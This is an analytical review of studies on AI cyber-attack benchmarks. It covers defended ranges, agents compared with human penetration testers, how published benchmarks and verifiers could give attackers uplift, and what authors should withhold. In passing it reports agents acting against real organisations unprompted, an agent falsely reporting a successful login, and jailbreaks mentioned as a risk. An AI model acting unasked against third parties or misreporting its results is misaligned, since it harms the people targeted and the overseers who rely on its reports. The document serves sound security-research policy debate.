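*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, compares attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company behind most of the study. Defenders could change passwords, block connections and isolate machines during the attack.

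Two of the networks came from MHBench, where each attack lasted an hour. The researchers tried protecting a single machine and protecting all of them. The other two were commercial training ranges, one modelled on a company and one on a healthcare provider and a government agency. On both ranges, the defender had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

| Network and defence | Taken without a defender | Taken with Opus 4.6 defending | Taken with alias2-mini defending |
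|---|---|---|---|
| Small MHBench network, one machine protected | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| Small MHBench network, all machines protected | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Large MHBench network, one machine protected | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 | 18–20 |
| Large MHBench network, all machines protected | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company range | 6 and 11 of 13 machines, in two sessions | 6 | 11 |
| Healthcare and government range | 3 to 16 machines, in four sessions | 0 | 0 |

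The paper's headline result, that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, covers only the best defence on each network. With one machine protected, the attacker still took 60–70% of the flags, and against alias2-mini it took 85% of the machines on the company range. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines the attacker took against Opus 4.6 divided by the 11 it took in its best undefended session.

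That comparison may overstate the defender's effect. In the other undefended session, the attacker also took only 6 machines, because some workstations crashed. The attack's duration is stronger evidence that the defender helped, since it took 12 hours, compared with 4 to 5 hours in the undefended sessions. The defender had changed the passwords throughout the network but left the monitoring system on its factory login. The attacker got into that system and found one of the new passwords in its records.

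On the healthcare and government range, the attacker took 16 machines when the network was undefended and none when it was defended, but this gap partly reflects how long the attacks ran. Taking the 16 machines (including one that wasn't on the original list of 15) required about 48 hours over several sessions. The defended attacks ended after about seven hours and five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. The fairest comparison is probably with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in just over four hours.

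The attacker's zero scores against the two defenders also had different causes. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini did not detect the attack, and it put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. The attacker still failed, mainly because of strong passwords and other protections already in place. A low attacker score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the defender was good.

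The attacker was also easy to spot. Despite instructions to be stealthy, it scanned the network and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off thousands of alerts. The researchers concede that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter attacker. Most set-ups were run only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### What counts as a successful defence

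On MHBench's large network, the defenders stopped the attacker by setting the firewalls to refuse connections, which made every server unreachable. At a real company, this would also have shut out customers and staff. The score counted only captured flags, so the defence was still rated perfect despite the loss of service.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 15-minute matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams had to protect their own machine while attacking the other team's identical machine. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

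| Result | Share of the 46 team performances |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept the services running | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out throughout | 15.2% |

Defenders look almost twice as successful as attackers under the loosest definition of success and about half as successful under the strictest, but only the first difference is statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues take the results as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. However, under the strictest definition attackers succeeded 13 times and defenders 7, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. The matches are better evidence that the definition of success matters, since the defenders' score fell by more than half when they had to keep the services running.

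Nobody can repeat these matches with newer models because Hack The Box has discontinued the service. Benchmarks with opponents are especially vulnerable to this problem because they need both the targets and the defenders to remain available.

### When the opponent improves too

When a range has a defender, an attacker's score also depends on that defender. On the company range, Opus 4.6 took 11 machines against one defender and 6 against another. Researchers comparing two attackers must therefore run them against the same defender, with the same head start and knowledge of the network.

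*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defended ranges will resist saturation because better models will help both attackers and defenders. This may keep scores away from 100%, but it also makes them a poor measure of progress. Suppose an attacker and a defender are rated on the scale AISI and CAISI use, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If both improve from 1,000 to 1,400 in a year, the attacker's odds of success against that defender stay the same.

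| Attacker | Defender | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's, 1,000 | Last year's, 1,000 | 50% |
| This year's, 1,400 | This year's, 1,400 | 50% |
| This year's, 1,400 | Last year's, 1,000 | 91% |

If the organisers always use the latest defender, attackers seem not to have improved. If they keep last year's defender, they can see the improvement, but the test will eventually saturate. It is best to use both, testing new attackers against at least one old defender and old attackers against the new one, so that results from different years can be compared.

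The example assumes that one number can describe a defender's skill, which is doubtful. Alias2-mini was as good as Opus 4.6 on both MHBench networks but much worse on the company range. A ranking of attackers could therefore change with the choice of defender, even if the defenders were equally strong on average. The study can't show how often this happens, because every defended attack used the same attacker. It also can't show whether improvements in attackers and defenders would cancel out. If defenders improve faster, all the attackers could score zero, and the range couldn't rank them, just as it couldn't if they all succeeded.

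### Agents and people on a real network

Tests on real networks avoid the artificial features of a range, but few have compared agents with human professionals. In one that did, Lin and colleagues compared agents with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They ran the agent ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also tested six other agents, three of which found nothing because they refused the task or got stuck early.

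For each vulnerability, participants earned points for severity (from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one) and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows some of the results, with the numbers of valid findings calculated from the published percentages.

| Participant | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
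| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

ARTEMIS with several models came second overall and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it also came second on severity and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. The rank of ARTEMIS with GPT-5 is less robust, because it beat one of the professionals by only 0.2 points.

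The formula deducts nothing for false reports, which favours the agents. ARTEMIS made two false reports out of 11 when it used several models and five out of 11 when it used GPT-5, while eight of the ten professionals made none. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had sent it back to the login page.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version they use in their cost comparison, at about $18 an hour, used GPT-5 and came seventh. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents for the whole test.

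Agents and people missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS had trouble using a graphical interface and reported only lesser flaws there. The professionals gave up on an old server because their browsers would not load its outdated page, while ARTEMIS broke in from the command line. A range with only one of these targets would have favoured either the professionals or ARTEMIS.

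The study used a real university network, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Participants had only about ten hours of working time, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and the sample was too small for statistical tests. The study is therefore good evidence that agents could find real vulnerabilities at a professional level in 2025, but not that they could have exploited them unnoticed.

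RAND, a US research institute, gave novices and technically skilled users eight hours to solve a set of CTF challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage. In a follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. They needed only simple instructions and occasional help when a program froze.

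This is a striking change in less than a year, but the models were newer and could also act for themselves instead of advising a person. The study can't separate these two effects, although a novice can use the combination. In at least one case, a model benefited from what a different model had left behind on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. RAND takes this reuse as a sign that agents could exploit partly repaired systems.

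Sperisen and colleagues expect that unskilled people will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The results support this for unmonitored systems that resemble the challenges. The researchers say that tests need active defenders to cover defended systems, and that AI may be helping defenders too.

### From a range to a real network

An exercise by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, shows how much the defender matters on real networks. In 2026, its human testers attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Staff at a water company disconnected the affected machines within 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government body, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded.

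*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water company stopped the attempts from going further, but IntelFusions reports that the testers eventually took over the Windows network at both organisations. The two accounts may describe different stages of the exercise. Either way, the organisations responded completely differently to the same attackers and methods, and no score from an undefended range could have predicted that difference.

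The safest inference from a successful run is that an agent can carry out a particular kind of attack under particular conditions. Given the Zero Energy result, a company can't assume that good security controls will stop the best agents if nobody acts on the alerts. The NCSC's advice that organisations should reassess their resilience is therefore reasonable, even though the test had no active defender. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the result, so it is not an upper limit.

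The success rate on Zero Energy can't be applied to real networks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't show that it could break into nearly every company. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It also has no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems. Some of these differences would make a real network harder to attack and others easier, so even the direction of the error is unknown.

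A failure on a range is weaker evidence still. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on Zero Energy doesn't mean the model is harmless to real companies, many of which are much less protected. In AISI's July incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations without being asked to.

Rankings on a range are more likely than success rates to carry over to a real network, but only if the network's defences are similar to the range's. Suppose agent A completes 90% of its attacks on an undefended range and agent B completes 60%. A is noisy, so a security team would stop 80% of its otherwise successful attacks, but only 20% of B's. On a defended network, A would succeed 18% of the time and B 48%, so the ranking would reverse. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly identical evasion scores, which suggests that a large lead on an undefended range could shrink considerably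 against a good security team.

Evaluators could estimate some of this without adding a defender. They could record when an agent first sets off an alert and count how many runs would still have succeeded if a security team had cut off the agent's access 20 minutes, two hours or a day later. Even the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took about five hours, so a team as quick as the water company's would have had plenty of time to interrupt it if the agent had set off an alert early and disconnecting a few machines had been enough to stop it. At the government body, even GPT-6 Astra's 42.6-hour run might have finished before the security team cut off its access.

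## How could a published attacker benchmark help an attacker?

Researchers who publish a benchmark usually release its targets, its verifier and some results, and often an agent too. People who want to break into real networks can download these as easily as anyone else. Uplift is how much more they can do with these materials than without them.

In an invented example, a novice with a public AI model can break into 20% of a set of poorly protected servers. With the same model and an agent from a published benchmark, the novice can break into 30%. The benchmark's uplift is 10 percentage points, because the novice could already break into 20% without it. A criminal group whose own agent breaks into 60% of the servers might gain nothing from the published agent. Uplift therefore depends on the attacker, and it shrinks as other public tools improve.

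A published benchmark could give an attacker working attacks or unpatched flaws, or a ready-made agent. The attacker could also use its automatically scored tasks to train or tune an agent, and its rankings to choose one.

### Attacks, agents and rankings

A published benchmark would help an attacker most directly if it included a working attack on software that people still use. Building and running *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The paper withholds its agents' exploits and run logs because they would have given an attacker a working exploit against the vulnerable versions of the apps. Novices would gain most from a published exploit, provided it worked without changes. A well-funded group might have found the flaw anyway and would mainly save time.

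*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that covers attacks and repairs, uses only vulnerabilities that were already public and fixed. Publishing it can't reveal a zero-day, but an exploit for a one-day still works on any system whose owner hasn't installed the fix. The benefit to attackers fades as users update, which can take a long time.

A ready-made agent saves an attacker the work of building a scaffold. *CyberEvolver*, which its developers released with an evaluation suite, rewrites its own scaffold after each failed attempt at a target. Across three benchmarks and four models, its success rate was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the original agent, even when the original agent had 16 attempts at each task. But *CyberEvolver* may also need up to 16 attempts at the same target. A benchmark lets it start afresh each time, whereas a company might notice the first attempt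 and block the rest.

Plain coding agents did almost as well as specialised agents in the comparison by Dhakal and colleagues, and they solved RAND's challenges with only simple instructions. A novice who can already use a plain coding agent probably gains little from a benchmark's own agent.

Published rankings save attackers little money, because testing models themselves is cheap. Kassianik and colleagues report an average of $0.36 per attempt for GPT-5.5, so all 117 of its Cybench attempts cost about $42. A group that can run such a test hardly needs the published result. Novices would gain more, especially from figures showing which models refuse attack tasks. However, a ranking from an undefended range could lead them to choose a noisy agent that a security team would quickly stop.

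Benchmarks that test refusals could also help attackers. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests whether models help with legitimate security work while refusing requests that would advance an attack. Its developers concede that malicious actors could practise attacks in its environments or use it to test jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), though they consider this unlikely.

### Why a good verifier is also a training signal

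In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. A benchmark already includes a scoring program, its verifier. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of general-purpose models, states that verification for the attack tasks used in training had to be accurate, consistent and efficient because it "doubles as the RL reward".

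Much of what makes a benchmark fair also makes it good training material. Xiaomi built a stricter verifier for training because it considered CyberGym's too unreliable, partly because CyberGym's can reject a correct answer if the software's official fix was incomplete. Partial credit is also useful for both evaluation and training. *Mastermind* (2026), a system for reproducing vulnerabilities, uses CyberGym's milestones as graded feedback.

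A model can learn the wrong skill from training traces selected by a weak verifier. Milner and colleagues warn that when researchers select traces only by whether they end in a correct flag, nobody examines how the agent got the flag. A model trained on such traces might learn to look for carelessly exposed flags, which wouldn't help it break into a company.

Another advantage of a published range over a real target is that an attacker can restart it as often as they like. A real login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the attacker can't undo that. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between environments with and without a lasting state. An attacker could therefore improve an agent on the range first and use it on the real target only once.

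### How much training and tuning have helped

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CTF-Dojo specifically for training. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, they packaged 658 challenges from a public teaching archive so that agents could attack them and a program could check the flags. They then trained models of three sizes on 486 traces of successful attempts.

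The largest model's average success rate on three other CTF benchmarks rose by 9.9 percentage points, from 22.0% to 31.9%. Milner and colleagues quote a gain of up to 11.6 points, which presumably comes from an earlier version of the paper. About half of the 9.9-point gain is from InterCode-CTF, whose challenges are meant for high-school students. On the professional challenges in Cybench, the model's success rate rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, the equivalent of solving seven of the 40 challenges instead of two.

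Wei and colleagues studied how far an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without a stronger model or other outside help. Their agent initially solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF challenges with one attempt at each. Using eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, they improved its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which implies a success rate of at least 81%. The most effective method was to let the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts also helped.

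Part of the 40% gain comes from trying again, because the improved agent had several attempts at each challenge and the baseline had one. The researchers also picked the best settings using the same 36 challenges, which tends to inflate the result. The gains that take little computing mostly require a target that can be reset. Against a live network, an attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found takes more computing.

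*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a target system. It tests whether a model can turn a plain-English request into the exact command for one of 1,642 security tools. A program compares the parts of the command with an answer that the researchers checked in advance, so a model can be trained and scored without running its commands.

Training on KaliBench raised a small model's mean score by 7.5 percentage points. Without hints, its share of exactly correct commands rose from 19.7% to 32.2%. But the untrained model got 67.2% right when given a shortlist of 20 tools and their manuals, and training raised this only to 69.4%. An attacker would gain much more from giving the model the public manuals than from training it. A correct command is also only one step of an attack, since the agent still has to decide what to try and interpret the result.

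Training can have a much larger effect on a narrow skill. Normann, Happe and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, 2026) trained a small model to gain administrator rights on a Linux machine where it already had an ordinary account. They generated practice machines automatically and kept the passwords, file locations and other details of the test machines out of the training data. The model succeeded within 20 rounds of interaction in 40.8% of attempts before training, 79.2% after learning from a larger model's successful traces, and 93.3% after reinforcement learning.

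The test had 12 scenarios with ten runs each, so 93.3% means 112 successes out of 120. All eight failures were in the one family of weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, so the model must have succeeded in only two of the ten runs there. The training made the model very reliable on the types of weakness it covered, but an attacker couldn't count on that with a new type.

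Xiaomi's results come closest to measuring how much a published set of attack tasks improves a model. The company released about 1,000 vulnerability-reproduction tasks with their verifier, and also used them to train a small model. The model initially scored 5.7% on a test of similar tasks. Training on the outputs of Xiaomi's larger models, which covered security and other work, raised its score to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on the released tasks then raised it to 47.0%, so the tasks and verifier added about 16 of the 41 points gained.

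Xiaomi's large model also scored much higher on CyberGym than its predecessor, 94.0% compared with 40.0%. The gain can't be credited to attack training alone, because the two models differ in many other ways and security made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks.

Attackers with moderate resources would probably gain most from this kind of training. They need people who can train a model and some computing power, but the benchmark saves them from designing hundreds of tasks and a reliable verifier. A well-funded group could build its own tasks, so the benchmark would mainly save it time. Most novices couldn't do the training, but they could download a model someone else had trained.

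### What attackers could already do

These studies show that benchmark tasks can improve agents. None documents an attacker using a benchmark this way, and there are good reasons to think the benefit to an attacker might be small.

Much of the material behind CTF-Dojo and KaliBench was already public, so the uplift for an attacker comes from the packaging and checking. CTF-Dojo's challenges come from an open archive, and players have published solutions to many CTF challenges. Zhuo and colleagues estimate that even an expert can need up to an hour to set up one challenge for training, or as much as 658 hours for the whole collection. Their software does it in minutes, and they acknowledge that their approach lowers "the technical barrier to training powerful cybersecurity agents". KaliBench's manuals are also public, but Li and colleagues kept only 31% of the examples they had generated from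 them, after removing errors and near-duplicates.

This part of the uplift will probably shrink, though. If a model can package 658 challenges in minutes, an attacker with a similar model can do the same without waiting for a benchmark.

Strong general-purpose models reduce the uplift further, because an attacker can use one without training it. The table compares three of the trained models with general-purpose models on the same tests. The Cybench results come from separate studies with different scaffolds and budgets, so only the size of the gap matters.

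| Test | Small model before training | Small model after training | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% | GPT-5.5, 94.0% |
| KaliBench, exact commands without hints | 19.7% | 32.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.7% |
| Administrator rights on Linux, 20 rounds | 40.8% | 93.3% | Claude Opus 4.7, 100% |

An attacker who can use the model in the last column would not succeed more often by training the small one. The small model's remaining advantages are that it costs less and is free of a provider's controls. Normann and colleagues estimate that their model costs about 83 times less per success than Opus 4.7, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card, where no company can monitor it or refuse a request. On KaliBench, Claude Opus 5 answered only 73.5% of the requests, apparently because of its safeguards.

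But some capable models can also run outside their developer's control. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five software environments, including flaws that weren't public. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 for its attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 0.519. With only nine or ten comparisons per model, the small differences mean little. Still, an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's safeguards can run a capable open-weight model instead of training a small one.

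Today's general-purpose models are an imperfect baseline. Some of their skill may come from attack benchmarks, since companies such as Xiaomi train their models on similar tasks. A benchmark could therefore help attackers by improving the next general-purpose model, even if no attacker downloads the benchmark. A comparison that gives every attacker that model would miss this effect, because the baseline would already include the benchmark's contribution.

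Defenders can train on the same tasks. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled labour used to limit attackers and that AI removes this limit. They want defenders to train attacker agents in closely monitored ranges and use what those agents find to build separate, purely defensive agents. They think attackers will develop attacker agents anyway, so holding back would mostly hurt defenders.

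Some evidence suggests that agents help defenders. Normann and colleagues cite figures from Mozilla, which fixed 20–30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, mostly thanks to AI agents. Like the evidence on attackers, these figures don't show how much benchmarks contributed to the agents' abilities.

Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from the same tasks. Heldt and colleagues also gave agents 209 publicly known vulnerabilities to exploit and repair. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, while GPT-5.5 exploited 201 but repaired only 178. This is only one pair of models, and they found repair ahead in some other environments, but it shows that progress in attacking doesn't automatically bring equal progress in defence. A repair also protects users only after they install it.

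Attackers might also be slow to adopt such agents, because a real intrusion requires stealth and reliability. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues reply that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools once those tools were cheap enough. That is plausible, but it is based on past technologies and gives no evidence on whether attackers would train on a benchmark or simply use the best available model.

### What would measure the uplift directly

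The most direct test would be a randomised experiment. Researchers would give every participant the same general-purpose models, ordinary tools, internet access, time and budget. A randomly chosen half would also get a published benchmark. All participants would then attack a new, private range. The difference in success between the two groups would be the benchmark's uplift under those conditions. Running the experiment separately with novices and professionals would show which of them benefit.

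Existing studies of people don't make this comparison. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), one student without hacking experience used a ready-made agent framework on CTF challenges. This case study can show where a novice struggles, but not how the student would have done with an ordinary coding agent. RAND's studies tested the effect of AI, but no group also received a benchmark.

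A convincing experiment would need many participants. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 40 per group to detect a rise from 20% to 50%. A small study that found no significant difference would therefore rule out only a large uplift.

An experiment on training should use teams that start with the same model and computing budget, and give only some of them the published tasks and verifier. The others could collect public CTF files, write their own tasks or use AI to package them. The final test should include unfamiliar types of weakness and an active defender, since high scores on similar tasks can hide the kind of failure that Normann and colleagues found. It should also compare the trained agents with the best general-purpose model available,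 because a team might get better results by using that model and skipping the training.

Evidence from real attacks would show whether criminals use benchmarks. Investigators might find a benchmark's agent or task files on a seized computer, or recognise its code in an attack. Training a model on a benchmark would be harder to detect, because a model's behaviour rarely reveals which tasks it learned from. Finding no traces would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had trained on a benchmark. Download counts wouldn't help much either, since they don't distinguish attackers from researchers.

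## What should benchmark authors publish and what should they withhold?

Nobody has measured how much a published benchmark helps attackers, so authors have to decide what to release without that information. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues released all of Cybench's code and data and explained why at length. *MobileCybench* (2026), which has the same lead author, cites that decision as a precedent but withholds much more.

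### Cybench's case for releasing everything

Zhang and colleagues compared their agent to Metasploit, a free tool that penetration testers rely on even though criminals can use it too. They cited earlier work arguing that restrictions on such tools mostly hurt law-abiding users, because criminals can get equivalents on black markets. Other researchers had already published similar agents and CTF collections, so releasing another would add little risk. Release would also let scientists check the results and build on them, and give governments evidence for regulation. AISI and OpenAI had their own CTF tests, but outsiders couldn't readily run them.

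The agents' poor performance was also reassuring. The best one solved 17.5% of the tasks, and without hints none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues warned that agents might soon improve, and that their own release might speed this up.

It has changed. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of nearly the same tasks in 2026. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found that the model could also turn 120 of 898 known flaws into working exploits within two hours each, including 22 in the Linux kernel.

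Researchers who build attack agents still often write that their prototypes are too weak for real misuse. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) think this argument is much weaker than it used to be. They cite a case from July 2026 in which someone used an open-source scaffold to break into Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. The case shows that attackers use published scaffolds, though the paper doesn't connect it to a benchmark.

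### How much of the case survives

Cybench hasn't necessarily become more dangerous as models have grown stronger. Its agent, with 15 steps and a very short memory, is much weaker than the coding agents anyone can now download. Attackers would probably be no worse off today if Cybench's agent had stayed private.

Authors can't count on every scaffold ageing like this, though. Happe and colleagues describe a toolmaker who builds in good safeguards, only for a user to swap in a newer model that gets around them. Cochise, a scaffold by two of the paper's three authors, reportedly became 16 to 25 times more successful with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Authors can't take back a published scaffold if newer models make it more capable.

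The argument that similar tools already exist still justifies publishing things that have public equivalents, such as another set of old CTF tasks, but it doesn't justify publishing a new exploit. It also has no natural stopping point, since every release becomes a precedent for the next.

Happe and colleagues also object to comparisons with tools like Metasploit. Unlike Metasploit, which has a fixed set of attacks and leaves the choice of target to a person, an agent chooses its own actions, may stray from its target, and needs much less skill to operate. Happe and colleagues consider this combination new, even if any one of the differences might be manageable.

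This is a good objection to releasing an agent, but it hardly applies to the rest of a benchmark, because practice machines and a verifier don't attack anyone. They are closer to teaching material. The two studies of hacking education that Happe and colleagues cite both conclude that defenders have to learn attack techniques, with safeguards such as supervision and codes of conduct.

The scientific and regulatory arguments for release hold up best, because they never assumed that agents were weak. If anything, reliable measurements matter more now that agents are stronger. But these arguments justify releasing only what others need to check and extend the results, which may not be everything.

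### What older disputes suggest

Since the 1990s, security researchers have argued about whether to publish vulnerabilities and attack tools. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish immediately to force defenders to act. Software companies preferred what became known as responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and waits for a fix.

Responsible disclosure suits a benchmark's unpatched flaws. Happe and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit an agent, which may attack software its authors have never heard of, so there is no developer to notify and no fix to wait for.

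Governments have also tried to restrict whole categories of tools. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Researchers and companies protested that this would hinder ordinary security work, such as reporting a vulnerability across a border. The United States declined to implement the original text, and negotiators later narrowed it. Benchmark authors can avoid the same mistake by restricting particular files instead of everything that could be called offensive.

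Restrictions can hurt defenders in other ways too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. The company used an open-weight model instead. This is a strong argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but a weaker one for open benchmarks, because defenders don't need benchmarks while they are responding to an attack.

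Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models, but would keep those with strong attack skills behind controlled access and identity checks. When research improves both attack and defence, they would put similar controls on the attacking parts.

### What authors have released

The table shows the choices made for five benchmarks and studies, along with one government range.

| Benchmark or study | Public | Available later or on request | Withheld |
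|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Tasks, environments, answers, solution scripts, agent | – | – |
| *MobileCybench* | Test software, 13 app environments, 495 checks, 5 of the flaws it uncovered | Its other test flaws, as fixes ship | Agents' exploits and run logs |
| AgentCyberRange, range track | CAGE toolchain | Range files, after manual review | – |
| Dhakal and colleagues | Test software, settings, results of each attempt, a few redacted traces | – | Full logs |
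| Heldt and colleagues, nonpublic flaws | Anonymised results, analysis scripts | Environments, on request | Code, exploit instructions, patches and traces, pending disclosure |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Results and a description | – | The range |

**Flaws and exploits.** *MobileCybench* has the clearest reason to withhold something, because it tests real Android apps, some with more than a million downloads. One of its agents found that any other app on the phone could give the home-automation app Home Assistant a false location. This flaw, now public, could have let a burglar in, because Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. Of the 23 flaws the researchers reported, maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched 7 by the time of the paper.

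Withholding the exploits slows attackers down but doesn't stop them from finding the same flaws. Given only the app and two attempts of two hours each, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one security check in 7 of the 13 apps. Because the apps are open source, anyone with access to the same model could try this without the benchmark. The benchmark saves them some preparation, since the researchers spent about 30 hours per app working out the security rules and writing the checks.

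Wang and colleagues show that others can easily reconstruct withheld material. The inputs that Google's automated testing uses to trigger flaws in V8 are private, but the researchers recovered equivalent inputs from tests that shipped with the fixes. In other software, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write triggering inputs for some flaws that had no public ones.

A full trace is the best evidence of how an agent got its result, but it can also contain a working attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns jailbreaks rather than attacker agents, suggests a useful test. Authors should ask whether the information only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort and skill needed to exploit it.

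*MobileCybench*'s logs fail this test because they contain working exploits. Dhakal and colleagues withheld their full logs to avoid spreading collections of attack code, but their case for withholding is much weaker because their agents attacked only deliberately vulnerable practice applications and found no new flaws. Publishing the logs would have let others check whether each flag came from a real attack, but it would also have exposed solutions that future models might learn. Delaying publication might have been better than publishing the logs immediately or withholding them.

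The company networks in AgentCyberRange are only partly open, although Liu and colleagues describe AgentCyberRange as open. OpenCyberRange reviews each request for the range files by hand. Users must agree not to pass the files on, train models on them or use them to improve an agent. On the application form, applicants give their name, institution, country, institutional email address and intended use.

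The files' description also lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which normally lets anyone redistribute and modify the material. OpenCyberRange's terms therefore contradict each other, which could make the restrictions harder to enforce.

AgentCyberRange's 18 zero-days are in the web track, so the restrictions on the range files don't cover them. The developers of the affected software knew about all 18 before the release, but the ethics statement doesn't give the number they had fixed by then, which matters more to users. If they had patched them at the same rate as the developers in *MobileCybench*, about a dozen would still have been unpatched at release.

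The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its range, The Last Ones, private, but it has released some of the software behind its tests. Other researchers can use this package, Inspect Cyber, to build capture-the-flag (CTF) and range evaluations. They could build a range similar to The Last Ones, but they can't rerun AISI's.

*Ten Thousand Cyber Labs for Training & Eval*, a post introducing a large open set of practice tasks, takes nearly the same position as OpenCyberRange on what to withhold. It argues that security tools are mostly best when they are open, because defenders benefit too, but it makes an exception for unknown vulnerabilities and the code that exploits them. Unlike OpenCyberRange, it explicitly offers its tasks for training as well as testing, so the two projects disagree about whether outsiders should use a benchmark to build better attackers.

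### What readers can no longer check

Withholding material protects users and keeps solutions out of training data, but it also hides mistakes. Because outsiders could examine CVE-Bench's verifier, they found that it had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. A similar fault in a private verifier could go unnoticed for years.

Readers lose fairly little from what *MobileCybench* withholds. Anyone can rerun the agents and see how often they violate a security check. But to identify the flaw behind a violation, *MobileCybench* replays the exploit on a patched and an unpatched version of the app, and only some of these pairs of versions have been released. So readers can't confirm that the agents found 19 different flaws, or that GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 of them.

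The researchers also edited five checks after they had caught an agent, and then re-scored the saved exploits. They report that re-scoring restored one success and removed another, leaving the total unchanged. Readers can inspect the edits but can't repeat the re-scoring.

Heldt and colleagues withheld much more. They published anonymised scores and the scripts that turn those scores into the paper's tables, so readers can check the arithmetic but not whether the agents deserved the scores. In two of the five nonpublic environments, none of the seven systems earned any credit for its repairs. The flaws may be very hard to repair, or the tests may reject good repairs. Readers can't tell which without the code, the patches and the tests.

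That worry is reasonable, because Heldt and colleagues had to discard two of 50 planned runs in one experiment after finding errors in their own tests. They acknowledge a "reproducibility dilemma" and offer to help other researchers reproduce the full study under controlled access once disclosure allows it.

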